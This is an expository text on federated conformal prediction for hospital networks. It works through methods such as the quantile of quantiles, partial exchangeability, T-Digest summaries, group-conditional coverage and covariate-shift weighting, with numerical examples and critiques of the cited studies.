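Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity*, nevertheless revive the idea of averaging the sites' thresholds, weighting each by the site's number of calibration cases. They call the weighted average a heuristic and prove only that coverage approaches the target as calibration sets grow and the differences between sites vanish. On tissue images with a 95% target, median coverage at their six simulated sites was close to the target, ranging from 94.1% to 95.9%, but fell below it at three sites.

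### Ranking the thresholds instead

The method of Humbert and colleagues replaces the average with a second ranking. There are m sites with n calibration cases each:

1. Each site sorts its n scores and sends the ℓth smallest to the server.
2. The server sorts the m numbers it receives and takes the kth smallest as the threshold.
3. Every site uses this threshold for its new patients.

The result is a quantile of quantiles. Each site discloses only one score, and the 2023 paper adds a version with random noise for networks that don't want to disclose even that. The remaining problem is to choose ℓ and k so that coverage reaches the target.

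If a site used its ℓth smallest score as its own threshold, its coverage would follow the Beta(ℓ, n − ℓ + 1) distribution from the previous section. A higher threshold never covers fewer patients, so the m thresholds and their coverages are in the same order. The coverage of the server's threshold is therefore the kth smallest of m independent draws from this Beta distribution. This holds for any model and any disease as long as scores do not tie.

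Let F be the distribution function of Beta(ℓ, n − ℓ + 1). F(1 − α) is then the chance that one site's number would cover less than 1 − α of patients. The exact expected coverage is a long sum that takes hours to compute for very large networks, so Humbert and colleagues prove simple bounds for it:

F⁻¹((k − ½)/(m + ½)) < expected coverage < F⁻¹(k/(m + ½)).

The bounds come from applying F to the m coverages, which turns them into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The kth smallest of m such numbers is k/(m + 1) on average, and applying F⁻¹ turns this average back into a coverage. Because F⁻¹ is curved, F⁻¹(k/(m + 1)) is not exactly the expected coverage, and the two bounds allow for the difference.

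To be safe, the server requires the lower bound to be at least 1 − α. Solving for k gives the rule

k = ⌈(m + ½) F(1 − α) + ½⌉.

The server applies the rule to every ℓ from 1 to n, discards any ℓ for which k exceeds m, and keeps the pair (ℓ, k) with the smallest upper bound. It needs only m, n and α, so the network can fix ℓ and k before anyone looks at a score.

#### Five hospitals with 20 cases each

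For m = 5, n = 20 and α = 0.1, only three values of ℓ remain:

| Each site sends | F(0.9) | k | Bounds on expected coverage | Exact expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its largest score (ℓ = 20) | 0.122 | 2 | 93.7% to 95.1% | 93.8% |
| its second-largest (ℓ = 19) | 0.392 | 3 | 91.0% to 92.4% | 91.4% |
| its third-largest (ℓ = 18) | 0.677 | 5 | 92.6% to 94.6% | 93.3% |

For ℓ = 17 the rule gives k = 6, but there are only five sites. The server picks ℓ = 19 and k = 3, so it takes the median of the five second-largest scores. If the hospitals send 0.79, 0.81, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.97, the threshold is 0.84. It would still be 0.84 if the last hospital had sent 0.99.

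A hospital with 20 cases that calibrates alone at a 90% target also uses its 19th smallest score. In this example the method therefore amounts to taking the median of the thresholds that the hospitals would have used anyway. The gain is in stability:

| | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone, 20 cases | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 18% |
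| Median of five hospitals | 91.4% | 3.3 points | 4% |
| 100 pooled cases | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |

The median is almost as stable as the pooled threshold. Its average is 1.3 points higher because a small network has few pairs to choose from. For example, the fourth smallest of the third-largest scores would give just under 90%. The higher average explains why the median falls below 85% slightly less often than the pooled threshold.

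### How many cases the network needs

Humbert and colleagues prove that some pair (ℓ, k) gives an average guarantee with a finite threshold exactly when mn ≥ 1/α − 1. A single hospital with mn cases would face the same condition. For 90% coverage, the network needs at least nine cases in total, however they are divided among sites of equal size.

This theorem assumes that the server searches all pairs with the exact formula. The quick rule has a slightly stricter condition, (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ (m − ½)/(m + ½). Three hospitals with three cases each have nine in total, but 0.9³ = 0.729 exceeds 2.5/3.5 = 0.714, so the quick rule finds no valid pair. The exact search finds the largest of the nine scores, which gives exactly 90% coverage. The exact formula is fast to compute with so few cases, so a small network has no reason to use the quick rule.

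The high-probability guarantee follows from the same distribution. The server's threshold covers less than 1 − α of patients only if at least k of the m sites sent a number that would cover less than 1 − α on its own. Each site does so independently with probability F(1 − α), so the risk can be calculated from a binomial distribution. If each of the five hospitals sends its largest score, any one score falls short with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%. The chance that three or more fall short is 1.5%, so the median of the five scores sent meets a 95% confidence requirement. The second smallest does not, because its risk is 11.5%.

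Average coverage is then 96.2%, compared with 95.0% if the hospitals pooled their 100 cases and required the same confidence. This guarantee requires at least 29 cases, so none of the five hospitals could get it alone, but the cases can be spread across the network. In general, confidence 1 − β requires mn ≥ log β / log(1 − α), the same condition as for pooled data.

This works for the rare disease from the previous section, with three confirmed cases at each of ten hospitals. If each hospital sends the largest of its three scores and the server takes the ninth smallest of the ten, patients with the disease get average coverage of 93.3%. For 95% confidence, the server takes the largest of the ten, which is also the largest of all 30 scores. A server with the full list would choose the same threshold, so a single round loses nothing in this case.

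### What a single round costs

For larger networks, Humbert and colleagues bound how far coverage can exceed the target when scores are distinct. For the high-probability guarantee, the excess is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by √((m + 2)(n + 2)), so it shrinks like 1/√(mn), the same rate as with pooled data. For the average guarantee, they prove a rate of 1/(m√n), slower than the pooled 1/(mn), but conjecture that the exact search achieves the pooled rate.

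The bounds describe the rate and are useless for planning. At 80% confidence, the constant in the high-probability bound is about 30. For 20 sites with 200 cases each, the bound allows an excess of 46 percentage points, when only ten are available above a 90% target. The paper's exact calculations are much more informative. They cover 4,000 cases, divided either into 200 sites with 20 cases or into 20 sites with 200, and apply to any model with distinct scores:

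| Method | Average coverage with the average guarantee | Average coverage with 80% confidence of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All scores pooled | 90.00% | 90.40% |
| One round, exact search | 90.00% to 90.01% | 90.52% to 90.53% |
| One round, quick rule | 90.07% to 90.08% | 91.05% to 91.08% |

The standard deviation of coverage is 0.47 points with pooled scores and about 0.6 points with one round. Not pooling the scores therefore loses very little in a network of this size, and most of that loss comes from using the quick high-probability rule instead of the exact search. Across the wider range of network sizes in the paper, the excess average coverage under the exact search falls almost exactly in proportion to 1/(mn), which supports the conjecture.

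The paper also tested the methods on five public regression datasets, covering subjects such as bicycle rentals, crime rates and the strength of concrete. It held out 40% of each dataset for calibration and divided those cases either among ten sites or among 40 or 80 sites with ten cases each. Over 50 random splits, the methods' coverage and interval length were close to those from pooled calibration. Averaging the sites' thresholds reached 90% coverage on average on every dataset, but usually with much wider intervals. On three of the five datasets, averaging also missed the 80% confidence level when there were fewer sites than cases per site.

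None of these datasets is medical. More importantly, each experiment makes its sites by randomly splitting one dataset, so the sites' cases are alike by construction. The experiments confirm that the method works when its assumption holds, but they cannot show how often it holds across real hospitals.

### Hospitals of different sizes

Hospitals rarely have equal numbers of calibration cases. In the extension by Humbert and colleagues, site j, with nⱼ cases, sends the threshold it would use alone, which is its score at rank ⌈(1 − α)(nⱼ + 1)⌉. The sites now have different chances of falling short, so the number that do follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which is like the binomial except that each trial has its own probability. The server uses this distribution to compute the smallest k that meets the guarantee. Both forms of the guarantee still hold exactly.

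Average coverage was 90.34% with 4,000 cases spread over four sites and 90.24% with them spread over 25. For the high-probability version, it was 91.00% and 90.70%, against 90.40% with pooled scores. The loss is still small, but the test was easy because cases were assigned to sites at random with equal probabilities, so the four sites had 1,000 cases each, give or take 30.

A network of one teaching hospital with 5,000 calibration cases and four clinics with 20 each is much less balanced. Each site contributes one number to the ranking, whatever its size. The server takes the median of the five numbers, which gives average coverage of about 90.9%. The median is the teaching hospital's number only if exactly two clinics sent lower numbers, which happens about one time in three. Otherwise, the threshold for the whole network is a score from a clinic with 20 cases. The guarantee still holds,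 but most of the network's information is lost. If the patients really are alike, the clinics would do better to adopt the teaching hospital's threshold.

### Earlier work on undisclosed data in drug discovery

Drug companies faced a similar problem before hospitals did, because their data on which compounds are active are trade secrets. Spjuth, Carlsson and Gauraha (2018), in *Aggregating Predictions on Multiple Non-disclosed Datasets using Conformal Prediction*, let each data owner run a complete conformal predictor on its own data and then combined the predictions. In their experiments the combined sets were valid but conservative, meaning that they contained the true answer more often than the target required. A follow-up for numerical outcomes, *Combining Prediction Intervals on Multi-Source Non-Disclosed Regression Datasets* (2019), combined the owners' intervals. The combined intervals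 were less efficient than intervals from pooled data but more efficient than those from a single source.

One way to combine such predictions is to average p-values. A candidate's p-value is roughly the share of calibration cases that fit the model at least as badly as the candidate does, and the candidate enters the prediction set if this share exceeds α. Each owner's p-values are valid, but the average across owners has a different distribution, so comparing it with α no longer gives a coverage of 1 − α. Norinder, Spjuth and Svensson (*Synergy conformal prediction applied to large-scale bioactivity datasets and in federated learning*, 2021) therefore describe earlier work of this type as not producing valid results.

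Synergy conformal prediction combines the models' scores before calibration. Each owner trains a model on its own data, and the method merges all the models' scores for a compound into one. It then uses the merged scores on a single calibration set to choose a threshold. The merged score can be treated like a score from a single model, so the ordinary rank argument applies and the average guarantee holds. Owners can use different types of model.

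Norinder and colleagues tested this on 22 datasets of compound activity from the public PubChem database, using random forests. They measured efficiency as the share of predictions with exactly one label. Combining five models, each trained on a fifth of the data, was more efficient than the average of the five models used separately. Splitting the same training data among ten models was less efficient than splitting it among five, presumably because each model had less data to learn from.

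The method handles training on separate data but does not solve the calibration problem, because all the models need the same calibration set. A public database can provide one for compounds. Hospitals would need a set of labelled patients that every model can process and that resembles the patients at every site. Humbert and colleagues (2023) call a shared calibration set on the server unrealistic in federated learning. A hospital network with a large enough shared set could calibrate on it by the ordinary split procedure and would not need a quantile of quantiles.

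### When the patients are not alike

All the coverage figures for the quantile of quantiles depend on the scores having the same distribution at every site. Patients may differ between sites in ways that leave the scores unchanged, but a hospital that takes difficult referrals will have higher scores. Suppose two of the five hospitals take such referrals and send much higher numbers than the other three. The median is then the highest number from the three easier hospitals. It would stay the same however difficult the patients at the other two became, and those patients would get sets that are too small. Ranking the numbers keeps one that is extreme by chance from distorting the result, but it also discards one that is extreme because the site's patients are difficult.

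Humbert and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most a distance between two distributions, that of the number of sites whose score lies below a new patient's and the one this number would follow if all sites were alike. The bound is zero when the sites are identical, but a network cannot calculate it without knowing how its sites' score distributions differ.

Coverage can end up above or below the target. When Nguyen and colleagues gave their six sites different models and different mixes of cases, the quantile of quantiles covered practically everything on several datasets, but it listed all eight tissue types for a typical image. Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*, measured coverage below the target, which is the more dangerous error. With a 90% target and sites that saw different cases, the average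 coverage of the quantile of quantiles fell as low as 84.2%.

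## Guaranteeing average coverage over a network of differing sites

When one hospital takes the difficult referrals, the network's calibration cases no longer all come from one population. Lu and colleagues base their guarantee on a weaker condition called partial exchangeability, under which a new patient comes from site k with a known probability λₖ, and a patient from site k is exchangeable with that site's calibration cases. The sites can differ by any amount. One hospital can have older patients and another a different scanner, and some people can be patients at both.

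The guarantee is for the network mixture. Nguyen and colleagues note that it does not extend to individual sites, so one hospital can have far lower coverage even when the average is 90%.

### One future patient at every site

Site k has nₖ calibration cases, and the K sites have N in total. Lu and colleagues assume that λₖ is proportional to nₖ + 1, so λₖ = (nₖ + 1)/(N + K). The server sorts all N scores and uses the r-th smallest as the threshold, where r = ⌈(1 − α)(N + K)⌉. Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + K/(N + K).

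To see why, imagine one future patient at every site, which makes N + K scores in all. The patient who actually arrives is the one at site k with probability λₖ. Within site k, the future patient's score is equally likely to be any of the site's nₖ + 1 scores. The chance that a particular score at site k belongs to the arriving patient is therefore

λₖ × 1/(nₖ + 1) = 1/(N + K).

This is the same for every score at every site, so the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank in the list of N + K scores, as it would be if all the hospitals had the same population. It is among the r smallest with probability r/(N + K), which is at least 1 − α. When it is, at most r − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the threshold.

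The upper limit is looser because the server does not have the other K − 1 future scores. A new score within the threshold can exceed all of them, so its rank in the full list can be as high as r + K − 1. Coverage is therefore at most (r + K − 1)/(N + K), which is less than 1 − α + K/(N + K).

With ten hospitals, 100 cases each and a 90% target, N + K is 1,010, so the server uses the 909th smallest of the 1,000 scores, and coverage lies between 90.0% and 90.9%. For a single population it would use the 901st. If the hospitals turn out to be alike, the eight extra ranks raise coverage from 90.0% to 90.8%, so the method is only slightly more conservative than one that assumes they are alike.

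Allowing for differences between sites has a greater effect when the sites are small. The threshold is finite only if r is at most N, which requires an average of at least 1/α − 1 cases per site, or nine for a 90% target. In the previous section, ten hospitals with three cases each of a rare disease had enough cases even for the high-probability guarantee, because their patients were alike. If the hospitals may differ, the threshold would have to be the 36th smallest of only 30 scores, so it is infinite and the disease appears on every patient's list.

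### When the patient mix departs from the weights

The weights in the theorem depend on how many cases each site has labelled, which may have little to do with how many patients it treats. In the earlier example of a teaching hospital with 5,000 calibration cases and four clinics with 20 each, the theorem gives the hospital 98.3% of the weight and the clinics 1.7% between them. The guarantee would still hold even if the threshold failed for every patient at all four clinics.

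Suppose the clinics actually treat 20% of the network's patients. Shifting 18 percentage points of the patient share from the teaching hospital to the clinics lowers the network's coverage by 18% of the difference in coverage between them, so by at most 18 points. If the teaching hospital has 90% coverage and the clinics have 70%, the network loses 3.6 points.

A network that knows its patient mix can avoid this loss by weighting the scores. Each score from site k gets the weight λₖ/(nₖ + 1), where λₖ is now the site's real share of patients. The server adds up the weights, starting from the smallest score, and sets the threshold at the score where the total reaches 1 − α. The argument with one future patient per site still works, because each score's weight is again the chance that it belongs to the arriving patient. If each clinic treats 5% of the patients, a clinic's score counts about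 15 times as much as one from the teaching hospital. The slack in the guarantee grows from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point, because the 80 scores from the clinics now carry much more weight.

Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, study nearly the same rule for a population made up of several groups, using schools in a city as their example. They divide by nₖ instead of nₖ + 1, which makes the sets slightly smaller and the guarantee slightly weaker than 1 − α. The rule needs only the groups' shares in the target population, which a hospital network could get from unlabelled data such as admission counts.

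If the network knows the mix only roughly, it can set its threshold for the worst mix it considers possible. Lu and colleagues show that if every site's real share is at least 1 − δ times its assumed share, it is enough to divide the rank by 1 − δ. With ten hospitals of 100 cases each and δ = 5%, the rank rises from 909 to 957. With δ = 10%, meaning that a hospital's share might be 9% instead of 10%, the rank would be 1,010. There are only 1,000 scores, so the simple rule no longer works. The paper's exact calculation is less cautious because it assigns the uncertain part of the mix to the site with the lowest coverage, whereas the simple rule assumes that those patients have no coverage at all. If the mix could be anything, the threshold would have to reach the target at the hardest site.

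Nguyen and colleagues bound the coverage error for any new population, including one that is not a mixture of the sites. When the threshold is computed from pooled scores, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most 1/(N + 1) plus the average distance between each site's population and the new one. The distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. This bound can be far too loose. If two equally large hospitals have no type of patient in common, each is at a distance of 0.5 from their mixture, so the bound allows an error of 50 percentage points for new patients from the mixture. Lu and colleagues' theorem limits the error for the same patients to K/(N + K).

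### Sending a summary instead of the scores

The server needs a rank in the combined list, and Lu and colleagues do not want the sites to send every score. Each site sends a T-Digest instead, a compact summary that Dunning and Ertl (2019) describe in *Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests*. The site sorts its scores and groups neighbouring ones into clusters, then records only the mean and the number of scores in each cluster. A cluster that runs from the share q₁ of the sorted list to the share q₂ must satisfy

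k(q₂) − k(q₁) ≤ 1, where k(q) = (δ/2π) arcsin(2q − 1),

unless it holds a single score. Here δ is a compression parameter, unrelated to the δ for the patient mix, and the digest has at most about δ clusters. The arcsine makes clusters small at the ends of the list and larger in the middle. With 1,000 scores and δ = 100, a cluster near the median can hold 31 scores and one near the 90% mark about 19, while the highest score stands alone. This suits conformal prediction, which usually needs a threshold near the top.

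The server merges the digests from all sites by pooling their clusters, sorting them by their means and combining neighbours wherever the size rule allows. It then reads off an approximate threshold from the merged digest.

The error enters the guarantee in a simple way. If the threshold's rank is wrong by at most εN places, Lu and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − εN/(N + K) − 1/(N + K).

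For the ten hospitals, a rank error of up to ten places (ε = 1%) lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 88.9%. The server could restore the 90% guarantee by aiming for rank 919 instead of 909.

This requires a known ε, which a merged T-Digest does not provide. Wen and colleagues prove that a digest's estimate of the share of scores below any value is off by at most sin(π/δ), or 3.1 percentage points for δ = 100, but the proof assumes that the clusters do not overlap. A hospital can meet this condition by sorting all its scores first. Clusters can overlap once the server merges digests from several hospitals, and Dunning and Ertl write that this makes rigorous error bounds difficult. In their tests, however, merging 5, 20 or 100 digests was about as accurate as building one digest from all the data, provided the separate digests were finer than the final one.

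*Theory meets Practice at the Median* (Cormode, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) constructs inputs for which the error of a T-Digest is almost arbitrarily large. T-Digest also fails on random draws from a distribution whose values range from about 10⁻³⁰² to 10³⁰², with errors approaching 30 percentage points. On data with a more ordinary range, it is more accurate than ReqSketch, an alternative with a proven error bound. The large errors are unlikely to matter here, because scores between 0 and 1 would almost never span hundreds of orders of magnitude.

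A hospital network can avoid the question if the server sorts the clusters from all the sites without combining any. The overall error is then a weighted average of the sites' own errors, so sin(π/δ) still limits it. The server has to keep a few thousand clusters, which it can easily do.

At small sites, the digest compresses the scores very little. If a hospital has 100 scores and δ is 250, each cluster can contain at most one score, so the digest is the complete list. This makes the digest more accurate, but it discloses as much as sending the scores themselves.

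### Poor training makes the sets larger

Lu and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on image datasets that they split between simulated sites by label, so that each site had images of only some of the conditions. Federated training is much harder with this split than with a random one. They compared two training methods. FedAvg is the ordinary parameter averaging described in the first section. TCT (Train-Convexify-Train) starts with FedAvg and then trains a simpler approximation of the resulting network, for which the sites' updates conflict less. The table gives the mean number of labels per set at a 90% coverage target, with a model trained on pooled data for comparison.

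| Images | Possible labels | FedAvg | TCT | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 17.3 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 7 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 9 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Kidney tissue (TissueMNIST) | 8 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k, split by disease) | 114 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 16.1 |

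Coverage was 90% or 91% in every case. Poorly trained networks produced larger prediction sets, as expected from the rank argument. A model that gives a doctor three of seven skin diagnoses has the same guarantee as one that gives fewer than two, but the second is more useful.

The paper also reports set sizes as multiples of those from pooled training, but some of these multiples do not match the set sizes in its table. For FedAvg on FashionMNIST, it reports a multiple of 8.6, but the table gives 2.9. For DermaMNIST, it reports 3.1 for FedAvg and 2.4 for TCT, but these are the set sizes themselves, and the multiples are 1.8 and 1.4. The multiple of 1.1 for TCT on FashionMNIST matches the table.

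Accuracy explains only part of the difference in set size between the training methods. On the CIFAR-100 images that FedAvg, TCT and a third federated method all classified correctly, FedAvg's sets averaged 13.2 labels and TCT's averaged 3.2. Training TCT with a squared loss instead of the usual cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy by only three percentage points (from 61% to 58%) but nearly doubled the size of its sets. Choosing a model by accuracy alone may therefore lead to needlessly large sets.

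In the same experiments, a single threshold on one minus the model's probability gave 96% coverage for the quarter of Fitzpatrick17k skin images with the smallest prediction sets, but only 84% for the quarter with the largest.

### Coverage for overlapping groups

A network may therefore want 90% coverage within certain groups of patients as well as on average. If the groups do not overlap, it can run Lu and colleagues' method separately in each. But if it wants coverage for women and for patients over 65, a woman of 70 has two thresholds. Using the higher one maintains coverage for both groups but makes her list longer than necessary. The network can set a separate threshold for women over 65 only if it has data on enough of them, and the number of combinations can double with each added group.

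*Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, by Wen and colleagues, builds each patient's threshold from the groups the patient belongs to. Suppose the groups are all patients, women and patients over 65, with contributions of 0.80, 0.03 and 0.05. A woman of 70 then gets a threshold of 0.88, and a man of 40 gets 0.80. The method, which they call GC-FCP, finds these contributions as follows:

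1. Each site sorts its calibration cases into cells. A cell contains the patients who belong to exactly the same groups, so here there are four: younger men, older men, younger women and older women.
2. Each site sends one T-Digest per non-empty cell. With one digest per group, a woman of 70 would count three times, and a single digest for the whole site would lose track of who belongs where.
3. The server merges the digests for each cell. A score from site k has the weight πₖ/(nₖ + 1), where πₖ is the site's share of the target population. The network can choose any shares it likes.
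4. For a new patient, the server fits the contributions by weighted quantile regression, with the new patient included. It lists every diagnosis whose score does not exceed the patient's threshold.

Quantile regression penalises a score above its threshold by 1 − α times the excess and a score below it by α times the shortfall. With α = 0.1, it penalises an excess nine times as much as an equal shortfall. Raising the contribution for women slightly raises every woman's threshold by the same amount. For each unit of weight, the penalty grows by 0.1 times this increase for scores below the thresholds and shrinks by 0.9 times the increase for scores above. At the best fit the two changes cancel out, so the women's scores below their thresholds have nine times the weight of those above, or 90% of the women's total weight. The same calculation applies to every group that has its own contribution.

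*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) introduced this regression for data in one place, and Wen and colleagues added the site weights and the digests. Without compression, their theorem gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every listed group. However, one step of the proof is incomplete. The fit includes a copy of the new patient for every site, which gives that patient more weight than a past patient from the same site, so the two are not interchangeable. The guarantee still holds when groups are disjoint, because the extra weight can only raise the new patient's threshold. Wen and colleagues do not show that it holds when groups overlap, although the effect of the extra weight should shrink as the sites add cases.

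With compression, the stated bound for each group is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − sin(π/δ).

At a 90% target, the bound is 77.5% for δ = 25, 88.7% for δ = 250 and 89.9% for δ = 2,500. It relies on the result for clusters that do not overlap, so skipping the merging in step 3 is safer, although it makes the regression slower.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which contains images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and on the colon tissue images. Both experiments had five simulated sites, each with only one or two of the labels. They grouped images by the label the model predicted, using four overlapping sets of labels for CIFAR-10 and five for the tissue images. The table shows coverage in the worst and best groups at a 90% target.

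| Method | Objects | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold (Lu and colleagues) | 85.6% to 93.6% | 88.3% to 93.7% |
| GC-FCP, δ = 25 | 88.7% to 93.1% | 85.3% to 89.5% |
| GC-FCP, δ = 250 | 90.2% to 90.6% | 89.8% to 91.3% |
| GC-FCP, δ = 2,500 | 90.3% to 90.5% | 90.0% to 91.3% |

With moderate compression, the method nearly eliminated the differences in coverage between groups. The sets hardly grew. For colon tissue, they averaged between 0.98 and 1.11 labels, depending on the group, compared with 1.01 to 1.02 under one threshold. For the tissue images, strong compression was worse than having no groups, and coverage in one group fell to 85.3%. A larger test on ImageNet, with 1,000 labels, 50 sites and 40,000 calibration cases, grouped images by broad object category, level of uncertainty or both. With δ = 250, coverage in the worst group was between 90.0% and 90.8%.

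These results are good evidence that the method works for groups of predicted labels, which any site can work out from the model's output. None of the experiments used age, sex or ethnicity as groups, or data from separate hospitals. The sites must also agree on the groups beforehand and record them in the same way. The guarantee does not extend to groups discovered after calibration or to combinations of listed groups. For example, coverage can be 90% for women and 90% for patients over 65 but lower for women over 65, unless the network lists them as a group.

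The groups cannot depend on the true diagnosis either, because the server needs a new patient's groups to compute the threshold. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that involve the true label, but for data held in one place. *FedCF* (2025) combines groups and labels in a federated network, aiming to keep coverage similar across groups. To avoid trivial sets, it needs at least 2K/c cases for each pair of group and label, where K is the number of sites and c sets how close the groups' coverage has to be. For ten sites and c = 0.1, that is 200 cases per pair. A network with ten diagnoses and eight patient groups would need at least 16,000 labelled cases, and many more if some diagnoses are rare.

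## Guaranteeing coverage at every site in the network

A hospital with enough labelled cases can use its own threshold for patients it knows are its own, without help from the network. It needs other hospitals' cases when it has too few, or when one prediction set must guarantee coverage wherever the patient comes from. A reading service that receives scans with no record of their origin would need such a set. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, also apply the idea to groups defined by attributes such as race, which may not be permitted as an input when the model makes a prediction.

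### The largest threshold

If all the hospitals use the same model and score, and each has computed a valid threshold from its own cases, the network can use the largest of these thresholds everywhere. This threshold is at least as high as each hospital's own, and raising a threshold never reduces coverage, so average coverage is at least 1 − α at every hospital. The same bound holds for any mix of the hospitals' patients, even if the mix is unknown. The high-probability guarantee also still holds, because the largest threshold gives too little coverage at a hospital only if that hospital's own threshold would have.

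The rule needs one number from each hospital. It makes no assumption about how the hospitals differ, so it applies even when the same symptoms point to different diseases in different places. It only requires each hospital's new patients to be like its own calibration cases.

This gives hospitals with easier patients longer lists than they need. Suppose that a general hospital's own threshold is 0.60 and a referral hospital's is 0.95. For the patient short of breath in the first section, a threshold of 0.60 gives a list containing only pneumonia. A threshold of 0.95 includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 5%, which adds heart failure, embolism and asthma. Doctors at the general hospital would get this longer list even though their hospital's own threshold would have justified the shorter one.

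The rule makes the lists of diagnoses longer than necessary even when the hospitals are alike, because the largest of several thresholds tends to be too high by chance. With ten similar hospitals and 99 calibration cases each, average coverage is about 94% for a 90% target. With 20 cases each, it is 97.6%. If one hospital has fewer than nine cases, its threshold is infinite, and every patient in the network gets a list of every diagnosis. Using the largest threshold therefore helps when the patient's hospital is unknown, but not when a hospital has too few cases. TrustFed tries to shorten the lists by applying the rule only to the hospitals whose cases most resemble the patient.

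### Combining p-values and training the score

If each hospital has its own model, the thresholds are on different scales and their maximum means nothing. Yang and Jin compare p-values instead. For a candidate diagnosis, hospital k computes

pₖ = (1 + the number of its calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (nₖ + 1),

and the network lists the diagnosis if the largest pₖ is at least α. Suppose that heart failure has a p-value of 0.04 at one hospital and 0.22 at another. With α = 0.1 it stays on the list, because the second hospital would have kept it. A diagnosis drops out only if every hospital rejects it, so the list is the union of the hospitals' own lists. The union contains the list from the patient's own hospital, whichever that is, and so has at least its coverage.

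The union can be much longer than any of the lists it combines. If one hospital's list contains another's, the union is just the longer list. But if two models select different diagnoses for the same patient, the union contains both selections, including both models' mistakes.

To shorten the lists, Yang and Jin work out what the smallest possible set would be if the hospitals' true probabilities were known. Let fₖ(y | x) be the probability of diagnosis y for a patient with features x at hospital k. The smallest set that covers patients with these features at least 1 − α of the time at every hospital contains the diagnoses for which

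λ₁(x) f₁(y | x) + … + λ_K(x) f_K(y | x) > 1,

apart from possible ties at exactly 1. The weights λₖ(x) are never negative, and hospital k gets a positive weight only if its coverage for such patients is exactly 1 − α. These are the hospitals that are hardest to cover. If only the referral hospital has a positive weight, and the weight is 12, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability above 1/12 there.

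The paper's practical method, MDCP, replaces the unknown probabilities with a classifier for each hospital and learns the weights from training data. Every hospital uses the same score, the negative of the weighted sum, so the hospitals' lists for a patient are nested, and taking the largest p-value is the same as taking the largest threshold. A badly trained score makes the lists longer but does not affect coverage, because the calibration step is unchanged.

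In simulations with three sources and six possible labels, MDCP's sets were 34% smaller than those made by training a score separately for each source and taking the union of the resulting lists. Its coverage at the worst source stayed close to the 90% target. Each source had about 250 calibration cases. For numerical outcomes, the sets were about 22% narrower. The optimised set for a numerical outcome can have gaps, so a doctor might be told that a value lies in one of two separate ranges.

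Yang and Jin also tested MDCP on satellite images from six world regions, wealth estimates for urban and rural areas of Africa, and the use of medical services by white and non-white Americans. In the wealth data, a threshold calibrated on one type of area covered as few as about 60% of cases in the other. MDCP's worst coverage was near 90% on all three datasets, with smaller sets than the plain union. On the medical data, it reached this level for both racial groups without using a patient's group at prediction time, although calibration still required the group labels.

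The main drawback of MDCP for a hospital network is that the experiments fit the weights, and a classifier for the combined population, on pooled training data. Federated learning could in principle replace the pooling, because MDCP optimises an average over cases, but the paper's results do not come from federated training. The plain union does not require pooled data.

### Reweighting other hospitals' cases

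A small hospital that knows where its patients are can instead get a threshold for its own population, computed mostly from other hospitals' cases. This requires an assumption about how the populations differ.

Under covariate shift, only the mix of patients changes. Suppose that patients over 80 make up 40% of the small hospital's patients and 10% of a larger hospital's. Each of the larger hospital's cases over 80 should then count 0.4/0.1 = 4 times, and each younger case 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 times. In general, the weight is the density ratio

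w(x) = (density of features x at the target hospital) / (density of x at the source hospital).

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned these weights into a coverage guarantee. The source hospital computes its n calibration scores and gives the score for case i a share equal to w(Xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new patient's w(x). The new patient's true score is unknown, so that patient's share goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added from the lowest score up, reach 1 − α.

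The proof uses the rank argument with unequal probabilities. Given the n cases and the new patient in no known order, each of the n + 1 is the new patient with probability proportional to its weight, instead of 1/(n + 1). The new score therefore falls within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is exact for any number of cases if the ratio is known up to a constant factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum.

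The threshold now depends on the patient. Suppose the source has 99 cases whose weights add up to 99. If the new patient's weight is above 11, more than 10% of the total weight is at infinity, so at a 90% target the method lists every diagnosis for that patient. This is reasonable, since the patient belongs to a type more than 11 times as common at the target hospital as at the source. If the source has no such patients at all, as when a children's hospital is the source for an adult clinic, the ratio is undefined and the method cannot be used.

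Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weights on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using an artificial shift whose ratio they knew. Across 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary calibration covered 90.2% of unshifted test points but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted points to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from split to split than it had without the shift.

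#### Effective sample size

Coverage varies more because a few heavily weighted cases can determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb measures this by the *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose a source hospital has 100 cases, 10 with weight 5 and 90 with weight 0.5. The weights add up to 50 + 45 = 95 and their squares to 250 + 22.5 = 272.5, so the effective sample size is 95²/272.5, or about 33. The 10 heavy cases carry more than half the total weight. For the small hospital, the 100 borrowed cases are about as useful as 33 of its own, and the standard deviation of coverage is about 5 percentage points instead of 3.

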